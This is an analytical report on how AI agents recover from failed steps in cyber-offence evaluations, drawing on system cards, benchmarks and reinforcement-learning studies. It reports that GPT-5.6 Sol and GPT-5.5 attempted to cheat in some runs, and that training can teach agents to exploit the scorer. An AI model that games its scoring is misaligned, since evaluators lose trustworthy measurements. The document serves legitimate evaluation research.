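Two models with the same budget can get different numbers of chances to recover. A dollar limit gives more actions to a model with cheaper tokens. DeepSeek v4 Flash made an average of 145 tool calls per run on Cybench, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. A limit on total tokens allows fewer actions as the record of the run grows, because the model usually rereads that record before each action. With a record of 100,000 tokens, a budget of 50 million allows at most about 500 actions. Compacting the record allows more actions but can remove information about which approaches have already failed.

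A fair comparison needs the same tasks, scaffold, compaction method and number of runs. It also needs the same rules on when an agent may stop, how many answers it may submit and what feedback it gets on them. The evaluator should report refusals separately and choose reasoning settings deliberately, because those settings affect how many tokens the agent spends thinking instead of acting. The range of budgets must be wide enough to show where each agent's success rate levels off.

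Even then, the curves don't show whether an agent recovered from a failure or was just making slow progress. An evaluator could test this better by saving each run when a step fails and copying it. Some copies would continue with a fixed number of extra tokens, and others would continue after a message that the step had failed. A third group would start the task again with the same number of tokens. If the message helped, the agent had not noticed the failure. If fresh starts did better than continuing, something in the failed run was hindering the agent.

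## What developers report about their own models

Budget curves show when a run succeeded, but not what the agent did after a failed step. Developers can check this because they have every trajectory from their own tests and know how they trained the model. They publish some of their findings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Since o1, OpenAI's system cards have described how its models failed in cyber tests as well as how often. The scores come from repeated runs, but most comments on recovery come from staff who read some of those runs, and these comments rarely include counts.

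### Successive models on the same tests

In four cases, one evaluator ran an older and a newer OpenAI model on the same tests:

| Models | Test | Attempts | Help and scaffold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview and o1 | Professional-level CTFs | 12 per task, up to 60 rounds of tool use each | No help; OpenAI's scaffold | Solved 16% and 13% of tasks |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Five small cyber ranges | 30 per range | No help or a rough plan; OpenAI's scaffold | Neither solved a range without help |
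| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | CyScenarioBench, 11 scenarios | Not given | Irregular's scaffold | Average success about 25% and 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | CyScenarioBench, 10 scenarios | Not given | Run by Irregular without internet access | Average success 27% and 59% |

Only the last pair shows a large gain. In OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), o1 did slightly worse than its preview version, and OpenAI attributes most of the gap to the preview version following instructions better.

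OpenAI's o3 showed a bigger change, solving 59 percent of professional-level CTFs when given 12 attempts at each. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI attributes this to better use of tools and of long runs. The result is only loosely comparable with o1's, because o1 was limited to 60 rounds of tool use and OpenAI mentions no such limit in the later card.

#### How much help a model needed

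In the same card, OpenAI introduced two cyber ranges, one modelled on a small online retailer and an easier one with two machines. It gave its models three levels of help: the goal alone, a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution. None of the models tested (GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini) solved either range with the goal alone or with the plan.

The plan still helped o3 and o4-mini get much further into the retailer's network, probably because without it they did not know which parts mattered. They then got stuck trying to gain the ability to run commands on the web server, and the partial code got them past that step. They evidently knew what to attempt there but could not make it work, which is a failure to repair. OpenAI calls its record of progress rough because it left out some necessary steps that are hard to detect automatically.

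The older models struggled with the retailer even when they had the code, which they did not always read properly. Some of the later improvement therefore came from making fewer basic errors rather than from recovering better.

OpenAI expanded the set to five ranges for GPT-5 in August 2025. Neither gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning version, nor o3 solved any of them without help. With a plan, gpt-5-thinking occasionally solved two of the easier ones, a slight improvement on o3. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better. It solved the two-machine range twice in 30 attempts without help, and with a plan it became the first model to solve the retailer's network.

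OpenAI says gpt-5-thinking probably did worse than the smaller model because its runs were usually shorter. If so, it may have stopped before trying enough alternatives, and a stronger model can recover less often by stopping sooner. The results without help are weak evidence for this, because if the two models were equally good and had two successes between them, the smaller one would get both about a quarter of the time. When the models were given a plan, though, the smaller one did better on several ranges.

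XBOW (2025), which sells automated security testing, argued that a scaffold, not only a person, could supply the help GPT-5 lacked in these tests. XBOW has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the audits, in which the scaffold often mattered more than the model.

#### One success in many attempts

For the ranges, OpenAI's main measure without help is pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The standard estimate from *n* attempts with *c* successes is

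$$\text{pass@12} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{12} \Big/ \binom{n}{12}$$

One success in 30 attempts gives a pass@12 of 40 percent, and two give 65 percent. A chart of pass@12 can therefore make a model look moderately capable when it fails almost every run. Each attempt starts afresh, so pass@12 also counts successes that come from restarting, and it is weak evidence of recovery within a run.

Such results are unstable. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at the two-machine range in tests for its own system card, but succeeded once in 30 attempts for the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI attributes the higher score to the larger number of attempts. A model with a one-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 in a row about 58 percent of the time.

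### CyScenarioBench

The two most recent comparisons in the table use a benchmark designed partly to test recovery. Irregular introduced it in December 2025 and describes the method in *CyScenarioBench*.

Irregular's staff start from a real security incident and work out what the attacker decided at each point and under what constraints. They turn this into an attack tree, a branching diagram showing the skills and conditions each step requires, and build a new simulated environment around it. Some environments include monitoring tools that respond to the agent, or simulated employees who may not believe what the agent tells them. Irregular keeps the scenarios private and does not base them on published exercises.

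The three levels of test cover a single skill, a single branch of the tree, and a whole campaign with several possible routes. Irregular lists adaptation and recovery among the things that only the campaign level measures. When a step fails in a campaign, the agent may be able to choose between fixing it and taking another route.

The benchmark records wrong choices of branch, plans that lead to dead ends, inadequate troubleshooting and attempts at moves that are impossible in the network's current state. These records come close to direct counts of failures to diagnose, repair and pivot. However, for the models in the table, OpenAI and Irregular have published only average success rates and the number of scenarios solved. Irregular also acknowledges that it still measures only coarsely how errors build up over a long run.

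#### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that Sol averaged about three points more than GPT-5.5 on CyScenarioBench and solved one scenario that GPT-5.5 had not. A gain this small could easily be due to chance, but AISI saw a larger one on The Last Ones, which Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

Irregular adds that Sol performed worse when a task required quick decisions or logical coherence over a long period. Difficulty staying coherent would also hurt recovery, since an agent that loses track of what it has established can't easily tell which assumption caused a failure.

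#### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Two months later, Irregular compared Sol with its successor on ten scenarios. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol solved six of them at least once and Astra solved nine. These counts, combined with Sol's average of 27 percent and Astra's of 59 percent, roughly indicate where the gain came from.

If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, Sol succeeded in about 45 percent of its attempts at the six scenarios it could solve, and Astra succeeded in about 66 percent of its attempts at its nine. If Astra had solved its nine at Sol's 45 percent rate, it would have averaged about 41 percent across all scenarios, so more than half of the 32-point gain came from solving scenarios more consistently. This probably understates the improvement in consistency, because Astra's nine include at least three that Sol never solved and that were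 presumably harder.

Better recovery would make a model more consistent in this way, but so would making fewer errors. Irregular estimated that, across all its benchmarks, each success cost about a third as much as with Sol. Either better recovery or fewer errors could explain the lower cost.

### What staff saw in the runs

OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 often chose a reasonable first strategy and could correct mistakes in its code. But OpenAI's models sometimes failed to switch strategies when the first did not work, or missed an insight that the task required. These comments closely match this report's distinction between repair and pivot. Testers in the first PentestGPT study had seen much the same weakness in GPT-4, so extended reasoning had evidently not removed it.

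The system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that they kept to the objective of the cyber range more readily than earlier models, which resembles a reduction in drift. They were also better at running complex commands correctly through their connection to the range, which means fewer failed steps. Irregular also tested the two models and saw some strategic planning.

#### A pivot by GPT-5

The GPT-5 card contains the clearest example of a pivot. It comes from tests by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) that allowed 50 turns per attempt. In one challenge, which o3 had not solved, the agent had to retrieve a file from one of four machines.

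In one successful run, gpt-5-thinking first attacked the target machine directly and failed. It then carried out reconnaissance, found a file server and read its logs. After briefly trying two other machines, it returned to the original target by a new route based on what it had learned from the logs. The agent learned how the network worked before choosing its next approach, instead of trying variations of the failed attack.

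Pattern Labs chose this run to illustrate the model's abilities, so it shows that GPT-5 could recover in this way but not how often it did. Overall, the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs found it better than o3, although OpenAI's ranges had shown little improvement. In a separate post, Irregular still judged that GPT-5 was not a dependable tool for attackers.

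#### Recognising dead ends

OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6 with VulnLMP, an internal test in which agents look for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The agents can work for days and pursue many lines of investigation in parallel. OpenAI found that Sol needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 to tell promising leads from dead ends. In one case, Sol used a flaw to gain controlled access to memory, where GPT-5.5 had only managed to crash the program.

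Sol's main weakness was judgement. It had trouble deciding which leads deserved a lot of effort and ruling out bugs that could never become an attack. Deng and colleagues described a similar problem, an inability to judge how hard a path will be, as the root of complexity barriers. OpenAI says the campaigns were supervised and redirected over time, so the test can't show how many dead ends Sol would have left by itself.

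When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on real software, OpenAI's experts could intervene for safety and to check results, but could not give the model ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra had source code, standard research tools and web access, and could run up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the task.

Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found and exploited an unknown flaw in an operating system within 12 hours.

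This is strong evidence that an agent can now keep working through a long and uncertain task without a person to redirect it. The adaptation also shows that Astra could fix a serious shortcoming once it knew about it, although it was people who noticed the problem. OpenAI does not say how many approaches failed or describe a run by Sol under the same conditions. Astra could also use up to 64 subagents to pursue several ideas at once, so one failed approach would not necessarily have delayed the rest of the work.

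#### A pivot from memory

Another Astra run shows why it matters how a test scores pivots. In ExploitBench, agents try to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. On one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned vulnerability. It then recalled a different published one and used it to gain full control of the program.

By the definition used here, the agent recovered. OpenAI describes the case as a sign of contamination, meaning the model may have seen the vulnerabilities in training. Astra scored 100 percent on the benchmark, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested, but OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated.

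The same run would have failed on ExploitGym, a similar benchmark with 869 challenges, because a judge checks that the agent used the intended vulnerability. This makes the score a better test of a particular skill, but it excludes some runs in which the agent succeeded by switching to a different vulnerability.

OpenAI also tested Astra on vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ends. Astra still achieved full control much more often than Sol and used far fewer output tokens, so remembering vulnerabilities from training does not explain the whole gain.

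### Anthropic's comparisons

Anthropic's recent summaries of its cyber results mainly compare overall ability. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym to its tests and found the model stronger than Opus 4.8 but weaker than Mythos 5. Opus 5 had improved at finding vulnerabilities but was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

Writing an exploit usually takes many rounds of testing and correction, so the gap could mean that Opus 5 is worse at repair, or it could reflect a difference in specialised knowledge. Anthropic says that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that any skill probably comes from general improvements. It says the same of Claude Sonnet 5, which is also well below Mythos 5. If that is right, some of the abilities an agent needs in an intrusion come from training with no security focus, but recovery is not necessarily one of them.

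Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests, and did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of the tests the company describes.

### Changes between reports

A score from one card can rarely be compared with a score from the next. Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the problem can be, because it tested the same model for two OpenAI cards published two months apart:

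| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 11% | 14% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 12% | 15% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 5% | 17% |
| Short tasks, network attacks | 98% | 94% |
| Short tasks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 91% | 85% |
| Short tasks, evasion | 56% | 51% |

Irregular compared Sol and Astra on the same version of FrontierCyber because the benchmark had grown from 197 challenges to 226. On hard challenges, Sol scored 17 percent and Astra scored 39 percent. The July card gave Sol's score as 5 percent, so a reader who compared Astra with that figure might wrongly credit the new model with the extra improvement. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for scoring the difficulty of whole scenarios, which could make it easier to account for such changes in the benchmark.

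OpenAI's CTF scores have a similar problem. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that they rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. But o3 had already solved 59 percent of professional-level tasks in April, and in August OpenAI found that GPT-5 was only about as good as earlier models. The 27 percent figure must come from a different measure or set of tasks.

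The choice of tasks can also favour the newer model. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used 63 challenges that GPT-5.3 Codex had rarely solved, and Sol scored 96.7 percent. Some of those challenges were probably hard for GPT-5.3 Codex in particular, and on others it may have been unlucky, so any later model would look better by comparison. OpenAI retired the set in its next card because models had become too good at it.

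#### Scaffolds, budgets and scoring

*ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on the OpenAI model of that name, reports that CTF success rose from 50 percent with GPT-5-Codex to 76 percent with the new model, and that success on CVE-Bench, a set of web vulnerabilities, rose from 53 to 80 percent. The new model also did better on OpenAI's ranges but did not solve the most complex one.

OpenAI attributes the gain to the model's ability to work coherently through compaction. The model and the run's memory handling changed together, so the scores can't show how much of the gain came from better decisions after a failure.

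OpenAI ran ExploitGym with two-hour and six-hour limits for GPT-5.6, then replaced them with a token limit for Astra. Under the token limit, a slow agent has more time to recover from a failed step, but an agent that reasons at length has fewer tokens left for recovery.

Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to recovery. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built for security work, outperformed Sol on ExploitGym. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that it did worse than Sol on an open-ended task that involved finding a vulnerability, demonstrating it and writing it up. OpenAI says this was because the model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

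#### Safeguards

Refusals also affect comparisons between reports. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of a set of security requests, compared with 1.5 percent for standard GPT-5.6 with its safeguards on.

The issue has grown since GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI describes as its first general-purpose model with protections for high cyber capability. Anthropic goes further and releases some models in two forms. It says Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5 and extra ones added in Fable 5. Fable 5 refused every run in the Cybench tests.

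### The developer's access and interests

Developers have information that helps them judge whether an agent really failed to recover or the test was faulty. Outside evaluators may lack this information. In its early work on o1, METR had not been told which tool formats the model had learned in training. It estimated that about 70 percent of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model did not use the tools correctly. These were not cyber tests, but an intrusion agent with unfamiliar tools could fail in the same way, and an evaluator might conclude that the agent could not repair a simple error.

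Access to trajectories and training history also let OpenAI notice that Astra had recalled a published vulnerability, which an outsider with only Astra's perfect score could not have seen. The same access let OpenAI build a test from more recent vulnerabilities.

However, a developer has a stake in how readers interpret its results. A high score helps sell a model, while a low one helps justify releasing it with fewer restrictions. Many of OpenAI's comments on failure come from arguments about risk. It cited o1's results when it rated the model a low cyber risk, and it treated Sol's poor judgement about leads as evidence against placing it in the highest category, Critical. OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach that category, and Astra's card gives much more space to long successes. Some of the change in these comments may therefore reflect what OpenAI was trying to establish about each model,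 so the scores on matched tests are better evidence of improvement.

Tests by Irregular, an outside firm, offer a partial check on developers' reports. Irregular has its own tasks and publishes its own conclusions, including unfavourable ones about GPT-5 and Sol. But Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the firm as a trusted partner of OpenAI and other leading developers, so it is not fully independent of them. And when OpenAI and Irregular report the same result, they are usually describing the same runs.

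Developers also decide how much to disclose. The commentary on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max criticises Google's Gemini 3 card for obscuring many important results. Readers can seldom check a comment about recovery, even in a detailed card, because OpenAI publishes selected examples without the rest of the trajectories.

Developers risk counting a forbidden shortcut as a recovery. METR detected an unusually high rate of cheating by Sol on software tasks. OpenAI thinks this may partly result from training the model to be more persistent. In AISI's cyber tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in 15 percent.

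## Comparisons of reasoning settings and reasoning models

OpenAI's staff saw o1 correct its own code but often fail to change strategy, so extended reasoning did not by itself make a model good at recovery. After a failed step, it can still help a model work out what an error message means, compare explanations for it, and check whether the rest of the plan still makes sense. If a server refuses a login, for example, the password may be wrong, the account may be locked, or the server may not accept that kind of login. A model that considers all three explanations can choose an action that tells them apart, while one that acts immediately will probably try another password, which helps only if the first password was wrong.

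*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes a repair of this kind. The scaffold, Cochise, used o1 to plan and GPT-4o to run the commands on GOAD, the practice Windows network. After each task, o1 received the commands and their output and revised the plan. In one run, two password-cracking programs could not read an encrypted credential that the agent had captured. In its revised plan, o1 identified the format as the likely problem and included a step to get a new copy in a format the programs could read. The agent obtained one, recovered the password and confirmed that it worked. The experiment used only this pair of models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have planned the same repair.

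A model may score higher with reasoning switched on because it makes fewer errors in the first place or uses more tokens, rather than because it recovers better. Training may also have made the model depend on reasoning, in which case it is unusually weak with reasoning switched off.

### One model with reasoning on and off

Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with and without extended reasoning in five scaffolds. This gives 15 pairs of scores on each of three benchmarks: the short XBOW web tasks, the 13 practice machines and the longer attacks on GOAD. The averages over the five scaffolds are:

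| Model | XBOW tasks completed, off → on | Machines taken over (of 13), off → on | GOAD hosts taken over (of 5), off → on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% → 61% | 8.0 → 9.0 | 1.6 → 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% → 63% | 7.6 → 9.0 | 1.4 → 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49% → 55% | 6.8 → 8.0 | 1.4 → 1.6 |

All 15 pairs improved on XBOW and on the 13 machines. The paper reports XBOW gains of 6 to 10 percentage points throughout, but its results show a gain of only 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro in the PentestGPT v2 scaffold. On GOAD, seven pairs gained one host each and eight did not change. Results on the 13 machines varied by about one machine between repeated trials, so a one-machine gain in a single pair is weak evidence of improvement, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all 15 pairs.

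If reasoning mainly improved recovery, it should help more on longer tasks, which give an agent more failed steps to recover from. The results don't show this clearly. Reasoning removed about 16 percent of the remaining failures on XBOW, 22 percent on the 13 machines and 13 percent on GOAD. But GOAD has only five hosts, and the older scaffolds compromised at most two, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

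Deng and colleagues counted pivots for two scaffolds but not for the two reasoning modes, so it is unknown whether reasoning made agents pivot sooner. They also report the cost of runs with reasoning on but not with it off, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using more tokens. The scaffold mattered more than the reasoning mode. PentestGPT v2 completed 76 to 81 percent of XBOW without extended reasoning, while the best older scaffold completed 61 percent with extended reasoning.

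#### A much larger gain for GPT-5

In *CyberGym* (2025), an agent receives a program's source code and a short description of a known vulnerability, and must write an input that crashes the program. The researchers compared reasoning modes on 300 tasks with a limit of 100 actions each. GPT-5 solved 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning and 22.0 percent with high reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model Qwen3 improved only modestly.

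The agents had the same limit on actions in both modes, but reasoning allowed them more text per action. For the Claude models and Qwen3, the researchers doubled the maximum output from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. GPT-5 evidently used its actions better with high reasoning, but the scores don't show whether it wrote better first inputs or was better at correcting bad ones.

Part of GPT-5's gain comes from how poorly it did with minimal reasoning. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model without extended reasoning, solved 9.4 percent of the full benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9 percent with reasoning off. Because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to reason, some of its other skills may work badly without reasoning. Switching reasoning off therefore doesn't show how well an equally capable model would do if it was never trained to reason.

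In the same experiment, the two Claude models reasoned at length only after a message from the user, not after output from a tool, so the researchers disabled the models' tool-use feature for the comparison. If a recovery test leaves that feature on, such a model could run in reasoning mode without reasoning at length about a failed command.

Simple repairs don't require extended reasoning. In one example from *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 wrote an input that failed to crash the program, changed it slightly, and succeeded on the next try.

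#### A test with almost no room for recovery

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, found that switching on extended reasoning changed the scores of the two largest reference models by at most one subtask out of 171. The subtasks come from the CTFs in Cybench, and each model got one five-step attempt at each subtask.

This could mean that reasoning mainly helps with recovery, and five steps leave little room to recover. It could also mean that a subtask is too narrow for reasoning to make much difference. Testing the same models on the same subtasks with 50 steps would help decide between these explanations.

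### Gains with and without feedback

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating first attempts from corrections. The benchmark tests skills used to discover vulnerabilities. The agent reads the source code of a real program and has to construct an input that makes the program take a branch it takes only under certain conditions. The benchmark has two modes with the same targets. In one, the agent gets no feedback on its inputs, while in the other it can use a checker to see how close an input came and then revise it.

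The researchers ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, at three levels of reasoning effort on 60 tasks:

| Reasoning effort | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Medium | 2 | 17 | 15 |
| High | 11 | 23 | 12 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to high added seven solved tasks when the agent never learned whether an input had worked, and eight when it received that feedback. Feedback added about as many solved tasks at high effort as at low. Reasoning therefore seems to have raised *p*, the chance that a step works first time, much more clearly than *r*, the chance of recovering when it fails.

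With feedback, the number of runs that never reached the right function was almost the same at low effort (13) and high effort (14). Among runs that reached the function, the share that met the condition guarding the branch rose from 32 percent at low effort to 50 percent at high effort with feedback, and from 12 to 30 percent without it. High effort therefore raised the share by 18 percentage points whether or not the agent could learn from a failed input.

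This is the most informative result on the question, but it covers one model with a single run per task, so a gain of seven or eight tasks could be partly luck. Shi and colleagues advise caution about the effect of reasoning effort, and they don't report token use at each effort level. Constructing an input for a known target is also only one part of an intrusion.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also reports that reasoning made agents better at CTFs but found little sign of self-correction. Agents could submit up to three flags per challenge, and 83 of the 90 successful solutions came on the first submission. The paper concludes that the agents either found the right path and followed it accurately, or failed. The count does not establish this because it omits any repairs agents made before their first submission.

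### Reasoning uses budget that could pay for attempts

Suppose an agent can afford 20 independent attempts to repair a step, each with a 10 percent chance of working. It will succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

An agent with a fixed budget might get twenty independent attempts at a step, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If reasoning doubles the share of the budget each attempt uses, the agent gets only ten attempts and needs a 19 percent chance on each to do equally well. More reasoning can therefore improve every decision and still make the agent less likely to recover within the budget.

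In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning effort affects performance on reverse-engineering CTFs, where the agent must work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Agents normally had a budget of $3 per challenge. Claude Opus 4.7 got worse as effort rose, solving 51.7 percent of challenges at low effort, 48.3 percent at high and 44.8 percent at extra-high. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5 did worse at medium effort than at their baseline settings and improved only at the highest setting, with Codex rising from 24.1 to 34.5 percent and GPT-5 from 36.4 to 43.6 percent.

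The cost of reasoning could explain the difference. Opus usually failed because it exhausted its budget, so more reasoning per step would have left it with fewer steps. Codex gave up voluntarily in 98 percent of its failed runs, so the added cost would have affected it less. But raising the budget from $3 to $5 turned only 14 percent of Opus's failures into successes, which suggests that the budget was not its main obstacle. The decline may also be noise. The study ran at most 61 challenges for this comparison, once each per setting, so each drop for Opus amounts to no more than about two challenges.

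Switching reasoning off doesn't necessarily save tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that agents without reasoning took more steps to compensate, and each extra step processed the growing record of the run again. Higher effort often raised overall success, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort.

Whether an agent looks better with or without reasoning can depend on whether the test limits actions or spending. A limit on actions, as in *CyberGym*, prevents the agent without reasoning from taking the extra steps it would otherwise use, while a limit on spending leaves fewer actions for the agent with reasoning.

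### Long deliberation without a new test

Benkraouda and colleagues also compared what agents did in successful and failed runs. Agents in successful runs more often moved from analysing the program to writing a script that could solve the challenge, while those in failed runs more often repeated commands and analysed the whole program again. They found this contrast in every model they compared.

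Repeated analysis consists of tool calls, so it differs from extended reasoning, and the study doesn't show that higher effort produces more of it. The study does show how an agent can keep thinking about a problem without getting new evidence. After a failed step, reasoning is most useful when it leads to an action whose result could disprove the current explanation.

The study tested three instructions that change how an agent reasons between actions. With the first, called Ledger, the agent keeps a written list of established facts and open hypotheses. With ReAct, it writes down a thought before each action. With Reflexion, it criticises its own failed attempt and uses the criticism in the next one. The table gives the share of challenges solved in NYU-CTF, the harder of the study's two sets:

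| Model | Standard instructions | Ledger | ReAct | Reflexion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 28% | 31% | 36% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 34% | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 27% | 46% | 37% |

Ledger comes closest to keeping rival explanations in view, but it lowered the scores of two of the four models, while ReAct and Reflexion helped all four. According to the paper, the helpful instructions worked by making agents check their work more often and re-analyse the program less. This is some of the better evidence that reasoning can improve what an agent does after a failure. However, it concerns instructions rather than a model's built-in reasoning, and each score again comes from single attempts.

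Extra planning can also hinder an agent. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 13 penetration-testing scaffolds. One of them, Cruiser, has a module that repeatedly proposes the next four steps, but the agent usually carried out only the first before the module proposed another four. The record filled with similar, unused plans, which distracted the model from useful information. Peng and colleagues also found that as the record grew, single agents tended to overlook important clues and keep pursuing a wrong one.

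### Reasoning models and others of similar date

Comparisons between different models are less controlled, but *CyberGym* tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini dated two days apart in April 2025. Only o4-mini is a reasoning model. It solved about 2.5 percent of the benchmark, compared with 9.4 percent for GPT-4.1. The researchers found that o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the run, so its low score is weak evidence of the quality of its reasoning.

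In an earlier study of time horizons, the same version of o4-mini performed best, slightly ahead of the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), tested models from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro on five sets of security tasks. The best had a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert about six minutes. Peters thinks o4-mini's lead was most likely noise, since each model had one attempt per task.

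All three are reasoning models, so their order doesn't show whether reasoning helps. The study also gave agents little chance to recover. About two-thirds of its tasks were short command-line exercises, and the CTFs allowed only 15 or 25 tool calls. A reader of the post offered another explanation for the ranking, that developers can do more reinforcement learning on small models.

*PentestMCP* (2025) reports a small comparison on known vulnerabilities. In two of its tests, o3 exploited both vulnerabilities and GPT-4o exploited neither. In the first, GPT-4o identified the vulnerability but chose attack code for the wrong type of processor, and it had not succeeded after nine tool calls. o3 needed only four calls, which looks more like avoiding errors than recovering from them. In the second test, o3 used 13 calls, so it may have recovered from some failures.

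The GPT-4o version was eight months older than o3, so improvements other than reasoning could explain the gap. Grok 4, another reasoning model, identified both vulnerabilities but exploited neither, and each of its runs ended after three tool calls.

### The timing of the faster trend

AISI's faster trend in time horizons starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024, but the timing alone doesn't show that reasoning caused it. If reasoning did cause a lasting acceleration, growth should have been slower before then. Peters found a doubling time of about five months from 2019 to mid-2025, with no separate, slower trend for the earlier years. Lyptus Research's later figures do suggest an acceleration, with a shorter doubling time since 2024.

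The steady trend that Peters found is weak evidence against a change. It is based on seven models, only two of which are reasoning models, and Peters assumed that the two oldest would score zero on every CTF.

The sharpest gain in AISI's record, between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range, is a stronger objection. It came almost two years after reasoning models arrived, so the introduction of extended reasoning can't explain it. Better reasoning might explain it, and running GPT-6 Astra on the same range at several reasoning settings would test this.

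Even a large difference in recovery between reasoning settings would not show that reasoning at the time of use was the only cause. Extended reasoning gives a model room to notice mistakes and try another approach, but the model may do so only because it learned to through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI says o1 did.

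## Experiments that train agents with reinforcement learning

Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning teaches recovery by training one copy of a model on security tasks and comparing it with a copy that did not receive this training. Several groups made this comparison in 2025, mostly with small open models. They usually measured how many tasks each copy solved, but seldom measured what it did after a failed step.

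### How a reward for the whole task could teach recovery

In imitation training, a model learns to reproduce recorded trajectories, usually successful ones. If the recordings contain few failed steps, the model has little chance to learn how to recover from one. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, many of which go wrong. When it recovers from a failed step and goes on to succeed, the run earns the reward, so training reinforces the recovery along with the rest of the run.

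The main studies below use a method that compares several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, attempt *i* with reward *R*ᵢ has the advantage

$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

where *R̄* is the average reward of the group. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts capture the flag and earn a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one has −0.25. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

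Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent sends a broken command, fixes it and captures the flag, training strengthens the broken command as much as the fix. Training comes to favor the fix only over many attempts, because attempts with uncorrected errors fail more often. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so training can strengthen a recovery only if the model already manages it occasionally.

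The reward doesn't favour recovery over getting steps right the first time, either. If a step works the first time with probability *p*, and the agent recovers from a failure with probability *r*, the step gets done with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. A small increase in *p* raises this probability by 1 − *r* times the increase, and a small increase in *r* raises it by 1 − *p* times the increase. When *p* is larger than *r*, increasing *p* therefore helps more than increasing *r* by the same amount.

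The reward can also reinforce bad habits. If retries aren't penalized, an agent that resends a request until it happens to work gets the same reward as one that finds the cause of the failure. An agent may also learn to exploit the scorer, for example by finding a leaked solution.

### Reinforcement learning on security tasks

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, in two stages. In the first, they rewarded the model for matching the next command in expert walkthroughs. They call this offline reinforcement learning, but it is close to imitation because the model never saw the results of its own commands. In the second, they used agentic reinforcement learning on live CTFs.

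The model attempted 33 penetration-testing tasks from the AutoPenBench benchmark and 40 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Training | AutoPenBench tasks solved, of 33 | Cybench tasks solved, of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Plain imitation of the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| First stage only | 3 | 5 |
| Second stage only | 3 | 4 |
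| Both stages | 8 | 6 |

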